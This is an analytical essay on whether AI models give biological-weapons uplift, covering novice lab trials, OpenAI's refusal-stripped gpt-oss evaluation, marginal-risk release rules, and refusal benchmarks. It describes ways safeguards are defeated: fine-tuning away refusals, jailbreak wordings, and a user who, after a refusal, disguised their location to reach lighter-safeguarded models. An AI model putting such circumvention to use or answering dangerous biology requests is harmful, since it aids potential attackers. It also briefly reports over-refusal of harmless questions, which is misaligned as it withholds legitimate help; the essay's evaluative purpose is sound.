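Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that under the statistical model there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range. They also estimated a probability of about 86% that the AI models helped at all. The team decided on this analysis after seeing how few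 people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. But it uses much more information than a comparison of four people with five, and a modest benefit is probably the best reading of the data.

The combined analysis gave a success ratio of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. It would therefore be a mistake to cube the 1.4 figure and conclude that the models nearly tripled success on the three core tasks. The model group did slightly worse on one of those tasks, assembling DNA.

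All these figures apply to novices in an existing laboratory who did not have to obtain materials, set up equipment or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

### Where the models helped and where they failed

The models helped most with starting tasks and making progress on them. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached the step. The model group grew cells about six days sooner on average. It also needed fewer attempts, typically three instead of four for growing cells and five instead of eight for measuring liquids. The difference in measuring liquids is interesting because measuring tiny volumes accurately depends largely on manual skill.

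For DNA assembly, by contrast, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. As a result, although people using them submitted their first orders sooner, they got the right materials at about the same rate as everyone else. The problem was a lack of knowledge rather than manual skill, and a better model might avoid it.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading a description. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with models came to see them as less useful, while the people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

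Models had a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four question sets that allowed the comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that novices ask the wrong questions or can't tell good answers from bad ones. Hong and colleagues suspect the same problem in their laboratory trial. If they are right, some of the gap between computer-based and laboratory results will close as people get better at using models, even if the models stay the same.

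*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller study at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make common bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it finished. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with the model and three without it, though a final chemical test confirmed the protein for only three and two of them, respectively.

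Seven of the ten people succeeded, so one group had to come out ahead, and the final totals are almost no evidence about uplift. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck. The observations are more useful. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but some of its answers were so long that they slowed people down.

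### What the rarity of attacks shows

Sceptics of AI-assisted attacks can cite a historical record that goes back further than the few laboratory studies. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Olvera also argues, in *Tacit Knowledge*, that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and depends on muscle memory and trained senses, which nobody gets from reading.

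The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with scientifically trained members. In the early 1990s it tried several times to attack people with biological agents, but is not known to have killed anyone with them. It then turned to nerve gas, and in 1995 killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway. People who cite this case argue that if such an organisation failed with biology, a beginner with a chatbot has little chance.

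Aum's failure shows that money and scientific degrees weren't enough in the 1990s, but not that the cult lacked only hands-on skill. In one attack it sprayed a strain of bacteria harmless to people, which may have been an error of knowledge as much as of technique. A good adviser might have caught it. The cult was also secretive and badly organised. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar interviewed in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, has long emphasised that states and terrorists struggle to build such weapons because of organisational problems as well as a lack of tacit knowledge. A language model could help with some of these obstacles but not others, and one historical case isn't enough to establish the proportion.

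The rarity of attacks is also weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because attackers may simply prefer other weapons. As Olvera explains, biological weapons are hard to aim or time, and bombs and guns suit almost any attacker's purpose better. If hardly anyone tries, there will be few attacks even if success is fairly easy. This lack of motive is reassuring, since a model that teaches laboratory skills doesn't give people a reason to prefer a virus to a bomb. But attackers' motives could change, and a single unusual group could be enough to cause a disaster.

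Two experts whom Olvera consulted estimated how many people in the United States could already misuse published viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number at 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and more if he included companies. Michael Montague, a biosecurity specialist, put it at 40 to 70. He started with 400,000 to 700,000 people with relevant backgrounds, then assumed that one in ten had the specialised knowledge for a particularly difficult step, one in ten laboratories had the right equipment, and one person in 100 could work unsupervised for long enough.

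Montague's low estimate leaves more room for a model to make a difference. If a model gave the missing knowledge to everyone in his starting group, his estimate would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700. It would rise no further, because a model can't provide equipment or privacy. Sharkey's figures imply that many more people can already do the work, so a model would add proportionally fewer. These are rough guesses about trained people, whom neither laboratory study included.

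### Can a model put laboratory skill into words?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that tacit knowledge is not a dependable barrier. They say it consists of smaller abilities, such as choosing between methods or recognising why something has failed, and that a model can explain many of these in words. They questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged that all three gave accurate guidance.

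Brent and McKelvey's main example of an untrained person succeeding is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a large bomb and killed eight people with it in Oslo in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia author, summarizes their argument that Breivik had no formal scientific training, learned from the internet, and repeatedly had to solve problems that written instructions didn't cover. They think his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory work needed to handle animal viruses.

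The case and the 2025 trial both refute the strong claim that nobody can learn difficult technical work without a teacher. In the trial, nine novices completed the core tasks without a teacher, five of them using only the internet. More than half of the internet group grew cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

But this case was chosen because the person succeeded, so it can't show how often such people succeed, and we don't know how many others tried to build a similar bomb and gave up. It is also doubtful that success with explosives carries over to biology. Aum Shinrikyo made a working nerve agent but failed with biological agents. Living material can die or become contaminated without any visible sign, and counting the steps in a procedure doesn't measure that difficulty.

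Breivik also did all this without a language model. A model adds less for a determined person who can already learn enough from the internet. His example therefore supports Brent and McKelvey's claim that the barrier is lower than people think, but not their claim that models lower it further. To support the second claim, they need examples of people who would fail with the internet alone but succeed with a model, perhaps because they are less persistent than Breivik.

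The 2025 trial found few such people, if any, on the core tasks. Its participants had newer models than the three that Brent and McKelvey tested, and most still failed. Accurate guidance evidently isn't enough for most novices to succeed in eight weeks. Brent and McKelvey could fairly reply that they mean motivated people, who might work for much longer than a paid volunteer, and that the trial's model users got further through the steps. They could add that the trial didn't test skilled people, who can better notice when a model is wrong.

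The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A good explanation doesn't give someone a skill, but it can reduce the practice they need, which fits the smaller number of attempts in the trial. Lacking tacit knowledge seems to cause delays and failed attempts more than it stops people altogether. Researchers will need to remeasure how much models reduce those delays and failures as the models improve.

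### What the trial implies for open models

Every model in the 2025 trial was closed, but the result is still relevant to open ones. The same advice helps a novice equally whether or not the model's weights are public. The team had also turned off the safety classifiers, which removed one of the usual protections of a closed service. An open model as capable as those of mid-2025 would therefore probably have helped novices about as much, apart from any difference made by the convenience of a polished service with web search. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged its guidance accurate too.

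A model's date and capability therefore matter more here than whether its weights are open. A model released in 2026 could help novices much more than the ones in the trial did, and how soon open models reach a given level depends on how far they trail closed ones. Opponents of restrictions can reasonably cite the trial as evidence about models of mid-2025 ability, but it offers little reassurance about much stronger ones. Supporters can't treat high scores on written tests as proof that novices will succeed in a laboratory.

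As of October 2026, no research group appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used models released that year. The closest study, by Gupta and colleagues, tested planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They recruited 527 people with limited scientific training, 139 of whom worked on a biological scenario. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. The unnamed, then unreleased model gave "material uplift" for radiological weapons but not for biological ones.

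Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for that phrase. The model had to produce a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. A smaller benefit might not have counted. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study can't settle whether newer models have become better at teaching laboratory work.

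Trials like the one in Cambridge will always lag behind the models. The Cambridge trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Romero-Severson and colleagues think it is impractical to run such a study for every new model. They suggest using a few large trials to find out where models help, then building quicker tests around those points. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also complained that testing is falling behind.

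This delay matters more for open models, because their developers can't withdraw them if a later trial gives bad results.

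## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and the test of added risk

OpenAI faced this problem in the summer of 2025, when it was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss and the results of the Cambridge trial were not yet available. Its researchers therefore trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, as a determined misuser might, and compared this version with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models that anyone could already download. They concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little to the danger, and OpenAI released it on 5 August 2025.

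This is a sensible way to judge one release, but it works less well for a long series of releases, each compared with the models just before it.

### How OpenAI tested its own model

In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the release, OpenAI asked whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach "High" capability in biology, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI tested the model in its ordinary form and found it below High, but that result was little evidence of what the model could do after people modified it.

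*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused dangerous requests, then gave it extra training in biology and web searching. The company kept this version private. Part of the training was in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because the model had trailed human experts most on that task in early tests.

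The table shows how the altered model compared with human experts on OpenAI's five biology tests.

| Test | What it covers | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Information about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | Choosing the right explanation for a problem in the laboratory | 40% (average) | Above |
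| Tacit knowledge | Facts and fixes known mainly to people who have done the work | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Explaining what went wrong in a published procedure | 42% (median); 54% (OpenAI's higher mark) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining what went wrong in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

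The altered model fell short on the two tests that required it to work out why a procedure had failed and explain it in its own words. OpenAI built one of them, TroubleshootingBench, for this study. Scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used themselves and that could not be found online, then introduced realistic errors. Twelve other experts answered the questions, and even a strong one got only about a third right.

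It is hard to judge from scores like these how dangerous a model is. Experts who miss most of the written questions can still run experiments, because in a laboratory they can look at the sample and try again. A model that scores below the experts might therefore still be useful to a novice. But a novice might be unable to act on the model's good answers to the long-form questions.

### Why OpenAI concluded that the release added little

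The altered gpt-oss scored fairly close to o3. In the model card, o3 has the top score on virology troubleshooting, tacit knowledge and both tests of failed procedures. Wallace and colleagues altered a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, which scored one point above o3 on tacit knowledge and below it on the other tests in their paper. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such evidence, concluded that the altered gpt-oss was too.

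When OpenAI began comparing gpt-oss with other open models, the main rival was a version of DeepSeek's R1. In SecureBio's tests, the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1, even when R1 could search the web. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while the comparison was under way. OpenAI added them to its own tests and found that, on most of those tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

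On TroubleshootingBench, however, both the ordinary and the altered gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models. The test was designed to measure practical laboratory knowledge, and practical work was where most novices in the Cambridge trial failed. OpenAI's conclusion is therefore weakest for an ability that may be especially important. The gap could partly reflect the test setup, though, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools.

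That difference in treatment generally made the comparison more cautious. A determined attacker could also have improved DeepSeek's model, so the team underestimated what was already available and therefore overestimated what gpt-oss would add.

If the researchers failed to bring out everything gpt-oss could do, they would have made the opposite error on whether it could reach High, judging it safer than it was. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, that their tools were simple, and that an attacker might restore some of the dangerous material OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. They found that letting several copies of the model vote on an answer brought no improvement, but one team is unlikely to have found every useful method before the release.

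The margin for such mistakes was also small. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert marks on all but one of four biology tests, ProtocolQA. In July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. So the company published open weights whose altered version came close to o3, just after deciding that its next, more capable system needed stronger safeguards.

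METR reviewed the method before release, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of METR's account of the review. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether it should publish the weights. OpenAI says it incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations. When METR asked what score would count as High, OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. This is a serious gap because outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but cannot tell how much better it would have had to perform for OpenAI to withhold it.

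The Cambridge trial later provided a partial check, because its participants could use o3 and other models of similar or greater ability. Its result, though uncertain, makes OpenAI's decision look more reasonable.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Kapoor and colleagues proposed marginal risk for assessing evidence, and OpenAI used it to help decide whether to publish the model. Roughly, OpenAI would publish if the worst version of the model stayed below a fixed level of danger and was not much more dangerous than existing open models. Wallace and colleagues explain that they emphasized added harm more than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do so little after publishing the weights.

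The answer depends on who alters the model. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understood machine learning, had good training software, could collect specialised biological data and had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this attacker still couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

This assumes more resources than most terrorists would have. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of processor time to train the larger gpt-oss model. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that much computing would cost $4.2 million, which an attacker at the upper end of the imagined budget could afford. They would still lack OpenAI's staff, data and experience. A lone amateur would have far fewer resources, so the test probably overstates what such a person could do to the model.

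OpenAI defines High capability by the help a model gives to novices, but the attacker it imagined is an AI expert with a lot of money. A novice wouldn't need that expertise or money, because a skilled group could alter the model once and post the new weights online for anyone to download for free. The group need not have bad intentions. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result. OpenAI told METR's reviewers to treat better-resourced actors of this kind as outside the scope of the test.

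The added risk also depends on the attacker's methods, since people will keep finding better ways to train and use a model after its release. OpenAI used its own best methods, which were probably better than what most outsiders had in 2025. By 2027, many more people may have methods as good. They may also have much better open models, in which case hardly anyone would use gpt-oss. A developer who wants to know how much risk a release will add over several years has to forecast both the methods and the other open models that will be available.

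### How small increases compound

The main objection to the rule, which Bengio and colleagues raise in the International AI Safety Report of 2026, is that small increases in risk add up. If each increase is a percentage of the previous level, they compound, so the total increase is larger than the sum of the percentages.

Suppose the risk from open models starts at 100, on an invented scale, and each new release raises it by 5%. After one release the risk is 105. The next adds 5% of 105 rather than of 100, which makes 110.25. After ten releases it is:

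100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163

If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the previous model, the total increase is 63%, but a regulator who compares each model only with the last one would see ten increases of 5%. After 15 releases, the risk would have more than doubled, from a starting value of 100 to about 208.

Measurement error makes this worse. Wallace and colleagues warn that the uncertainty on some of their tests was several percentage points wide, so they often couldn't say with confidence which of two models was better. A real increase of 5% could easily go undetected. If developers treat "no clear difference from existing models" as permission to publish, a series of undetected increases could add up to a clear difference between the first model and the last.

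The rule also lets the least cautious developer set the standard. Once one company publishes a much more capable model, others can match it and truthfully report that they have added almost no risk. This can happen quickly. Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, and they strengthened the case for releasing it even though gpt-oss itself had not changed.

The 5% figure needs some scepticism because researchers measure test scores rather than risk itself. A model that scores 5% higher doesn't necessarily make an attack 5% more likely, since the effect depends on which step holds attackers back. Most releases also don't improve on the best open models, since many are small or specialised, so ten releases could produce far fewer than ten increases in risk.

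A stronger defence of the rule is that withholding a model that would add 5% to the risk prevents only that 5%, because the earlier models stay in circulation. Blocking the tenth such release because of the total risk would punish its developer for what the others did. The compounding objection is therefore a weak reason to block any particular model, but a much better reason for governments or developers to agree on a limit before many such models are released.

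### Fixed ceilings and fixed baselines

One such limit is a ceiling, a level of capability that no open model may exceed, even if it adds little to the previous one. In the invented example, a ceiling of 150 would permit the first eight releases, which bring the risk to about 148, and block the ninth, which would bring it to about 155. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends standards with clear thresholds for open release, along with stronger safeguards and more resilient societies.

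OpenAI in effect had a ceiling, because it asked whether gpt-oss could reach High as well as whether it would outdo other open models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could bring open models to High, and they advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk too. The objection that small increases add up is therefore unfair to OpenAI's whole procedure, though it does apply to anyone who borrows only the comparison with existing models. However, OpenAI kept its ceiling secret, which made it less protective of the public than a visible one would have been.

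Another reply is to fix the baseline at one date. A regulator might compare every new model with the open models of August 2025 and allow an increase of up to 20%. In the example, the first three releases would pass, with a total rise of about 16%, and the fourth would fail because it would bring the total to about 22%.

Arithmetically, this is the same as a ceiling of 120, but the regulator needs to know less to set it. Setting a ceiling directly means deciding how capable a model has to be before it is too dangerous, which nobody has managed to do convincingly for biology. With a baseline, the regulator only has to choose a date and an allowance. However, this assumes that the level of risk on that date was tolerable, and the allowance is arbitrary unless someone can connect it to actual harm.

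Both limits run into trouble when a developer ignores them. Suppose a company outside the regulator's reach publishes a model at 160. A ceiling of 150 would still block a model at 155, although attackers could already get a better one. The restriction would have nearly all of its original drawbacks and prevent very little harm, so it would be hard to call proportionate. Comparing new models with existing ones avoids this problem, but the ceiling is better at handling the slow climb. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the ceiling to the first developer to exceed it and judge later developers mainly by how much risk they add. That favors later developers, so a company might wait for a less careful rival to go first.

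Open models could also reach a ceiling soon after closed models pass it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High. They thought developers would then need ways to stop users training a model for certain tasks, and societies would need better defences against biological threats.

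### How common such tests are

OpenAI's rule can only work widely if other developers test their models too. In a May 2026 RAND review of how developers do this, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They propose four "proportional evaluation" standards (PE1 to PE4) and checked 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

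This result suggests that the careful testing open models need is rare. It doesn't mean that most developers ran no safety tests, since the standards are RAND's own proposal and a company could test a model's ordinary behaviour thoroughly without meeting any of them. The result also weakens comparisons like OpenAI's. If rival developers haven't measured the worst their models can do, the next developer has to do it for them or, like OpenAI, compare its own altered model with unaltered rival models.

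The US government doesn't fill this gap. It has a voluntary safety review for AI models, but the programme apparently excludes those with open weights (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). That is an odd choice if review before release is most valuable when nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

### Describing the attacker before the test

Even careful tests are hard to compare if each developer imagines a different attacker. A model might pass a test that assumes a student with a laptop and fail one that assumes a company with a laboratory. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, posted online in August 2026, Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the attacker *before* they run their evaluations. The description would cover six attributes:

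- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- the time available

Zhang compares specifying the attackers before testing a model to writing an analysis plan before a medical trial. Researchers who choose their main measure after seeing the data can pick one that gives the result they want. A developer could similarly choose which attackers to consider after seeing the test results. If an altered model looked dangerous in the hands of a well-funded group, the company could decide to consider only the risk from amateurs.

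OpenAI described its hypothetical attacker's skill, money and computing tools, but not how many people were involved or how long they could keep trying. Time could matter a great deal in biology because it allows more attempts. METR also had to ask for clearer assumptions about attackers with few resources, and by then OpenAI had preliminary results from altering one of its closed models. There is no sign that OpenAI changed its assumptions to get a convenient answer, but publishing the attacker description in advance would let outsiders check.

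Zhang's proposal would make tests easier to compare, but it can't ensure that developers choose the right attacker. A company could commit in advance to a weak attacker and pass the test honestly. This mistake might be tolerable for a closed model, because the developer can monitor who uses it and respond. An open model is available to every kind of attacker, including those the developer left out, so the description of the attacker has to cover the most capable group that might plausibly try to misuse the model. Aum Shinrikyo, which had wealth and trained scientists, would be a more useful minimum than a lone beginner.

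The choice of attacker also limits what a reassuring result can show. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. OpenAI showed that one skilled team, using 2025 methods, could not make gpt-oss outperform o3 on most biology tests. That was good evidence for releasing a model at that level of capability, but each more capable model needs new tests.

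## The open models of 2026 compared with closed ones

In 2025 OpenAI could reasonably claim that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. By mid-2026 people could download much stronger models. One of these might refuse an attacker less often than a closed model would, and the attacker could use it out of the developer's sight and modify it to suit the purpose. It probably wouldn't give the attacker more knowledge, since the best closed models were still ahead, though only by months.

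### GLM-5.2 and a test with no refusals

Z.ai, a Chinese company, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and on dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks and refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish that part of the test.

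A company can train any model to refuse, and publishing the weights doesn't by itself undo that training. A closed model with equally weak safeguards would also have answered everything. But Z.ai can add filters only to its own service, not to the copies people have already downloaded.

A refusal rate of zero is also weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. Many biologists do dual-use work for good reasons, so a model that helps with all of it may be doing what most of its users want.

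Guerra and her team at RAND evaluated several open models in 2026 and came to a similar view. In an interview, she describes their capabilities as "quite comparable" to those of the leading models. She names no models and gives no scores, so "comparable" could mean a gap of two months or ten.

### When similar scores hide a difference

Even exact scores would need careful reading, because many of the biology questions no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* using item response theory, a statistical method also used to analyse school tests. It estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together. Newer models have improved mainly on difficult tasks, which researchers think are relevant to real-world risk.

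Old tests can make open models look closer to closed ones than they are when every recent model gets most of the questions right. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, every recent model answers the same 90 correctly. A closed model also answers eight of the remaining ten, and an open model answers four. Their scores of 98 and 94 look nearly equal, but the closed model answered twice as many of the ten questions that could distinguish them.

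Average scores can also make progress look slower than it is. If a new model scores 98 where the last one scored 94, a reader might conclude that little had changed, even if the new model answered twice as many of the hard questions correctly. A flat average is therefore little reassurance that open or closed models have stopped improving.

Researchers have also mostly assumed, rather than shown, that the hard questions matter more to an attacker. The Cambridge trial is a reason for caution because models that scored well on written tests gave novices little clear help in the laboratory. Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI is advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

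### Which models refuse

Researchers can measure refusals more directly than danger. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 questions written by fifteen specialists with doctorates. The models should have refused 398 of the questions, some because the topic is too dangerous for anyone and others because only verified scientists should get an answer. The other 144 were harmless, though some touched on alarming subjects. Each model got every question ten times, since a model can refuse a question once and answer it the next time.

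The table lists some of the models and the share of the 398 dangerous questions each refused. Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models on 2 July 2026, weeks after their first tests.

| Model | Weights | Refused at first | Refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
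| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 41.1% | |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% | |

No open model refused even half of the dangerous questions. GLM-5.2 refused a third of them, so it does refuse some biology questions. SaferAI had tested it on dual-use tasks, whereas many of the BioTIER questions covered the small set of topics that the specialists considered most dangerous.

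The difference in refusal rates between open and closed models is partly a difference between developers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model, refused less often than the open gpt-oss-120b, and Google's older Gemini 2.5 models, also closed, refused only around a tenth of the questions. By July, GPT-5.5 was only five points ahead of OpenAI's own open model. Closed weights let a developer block dangerous requests, but several developers had made little use of that ability.

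They can start using it quickly, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing fewer than half of the questions to refusing nearly three quarters, because Google had added filters outside the model. It still answered almost all the harmless questions. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly a quarter of the harmless ones, mostly those close to dangerous topics. Marshall and colleagues also found that even the most cautious models answered most questions on one theme, which the researchers are keeping secret.

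An attacker can combine several models, but the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions (95%), and using six models raised the total only to 388. The four closed models in the July retest together answered about 60%, and Claude Opus 4.8 contributed none of those answers. The difference of about 35 percentage points is a rough measure of how much open models add to access, though it is probably too large, because older closed models would have answered some of the questions these four missed.

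It also doesn't measure how good the answers were. Marshall and colleagues counted any substantive answer, even a wrong one, and they call the result an upper limit on access to information rather than a measure of uplift. DeepSeek-V3.1 is an older model, so its answers may be worse, and an attacker might do better with 60 good answers than with 95 mediocre ones.

They also did not try to trick or alter the models. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of wordings that got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on many topics, so refusal rates overstate how well closed models are protected against a skilled user. They overstate it more for open models. Guerra's team found that removing the safeguards of open models was cheap and within reach of many capable actors. The Combating Terrorism Center, at the US military academy at West Point, is less sure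 that this holds for the largest models, and warns that the results are uncertain and the process can damage the model. But an attacker could try again on a fresh copy, whereas the developer of a closed model can block a successful trick after noticing it.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that the best safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open models are freely available. People could use this to argue for restricting open models or for loosening the safeguards on closed ones. The conclusion is overstated as long as closed models remain ahead, because their safeguards limit access to the newest abilities, which an attacker can't yet get elsewhere. The value of those safeguards depends on how long closed models stay ahead.

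### What a lag of a few months buys

Epoch AI's average lag of four months comes from an index of general ability, and CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 implies about six months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. It puts GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the best open models through most of 2025. None of these figures is specific to biology, but together with SaferAI's "few months" they make a lag of about half a year or less a reasonable guess.

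The four-month lag is the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. This lag exists without any restriction, so it doesn't measure how much protection a restriction would add. The added protection depends on how many developers the restriction covers.

Suppose testers find in January that a closed model has a dangerous new ability, and three open developers are on course to match it in May, June and September. If a government blocks only the May release, it delays the spread of that ability by one month. If it blocks both May and June, the delay is four months. If it blocks all three, the delay lasts until a fourth developer catches up or someone steals a closed model's weights.

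A country that can restrict only its own companies may gain no safety by doing so. If American law had blocked every American open release in June 2026, an attacker could still have downloaded GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open model. The case for restriction is stronger when the restricted developer is well ahead of every other open developer, or when several governments act together.

Delay alone also reduces risk only while it lasts. If a model would create a 3 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year (another invented figure), holding it back for four months avoids a one-time risk of 1 in 10,000. The yearly risk after release is unchanged. A delay reduces risk much more if people use it to prepare, for example by improving checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

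Some useful work fits into a few months. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The reason was the model's skill at hacking, not biology. The government review in the congressional bill could take 60 days, which is half of a four-month lag. Laboratory evidence takes longer. The Cambridge trial took about eight months from start to publication. If researchers started such a trial on the day a closed model came out, and an open model of the same ability followed four months later, the results would arrive about four months after the open model's release.

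Governments therefore have to decide what to do about open models before any trial has shown a closed one to be dangerous. They would have to act on quicker but weaker evidence, such as written tests, or agree beforehand on what result would trigger a restriction.

### What Anthropic could see

The privacy of an open model is harder to measure than its refusals, because nobody counts what people do with models on their own computers. But Anthropic has published some of what it sees on its own service in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in areas including hacking, surveillance and biology. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the people in the biology cases were working scientists rather than novices.

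*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes one of five such cases. In May 2026, a user asked Claude to draft a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's automated filters flagged the request, and the user turned out to have links to a military research institute. When Claude refused, the user disguised their location and tried Claude models with lighter safeguards.

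Anthropic banned the accounts, tightened its filters and shared its findings with governments and other companies. It also limited some suspicious accounts to older, weaker models. It did not name the scientists, because publicity might have harmed legitimate research.

Leong's title overstates the evidence. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic couldn't always tell whether the work was for weapons or for medicine, such as a vaccine, and chose to block it rather than wait for certainty. The users' behaviour is some reason for suspicion. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that they had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and obscured the purpose of their research. But a scientist in a country where Claude isn't available might evade the restrictions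 just to use Claude, and might obscure the purpose of the research to avoid a refusal.

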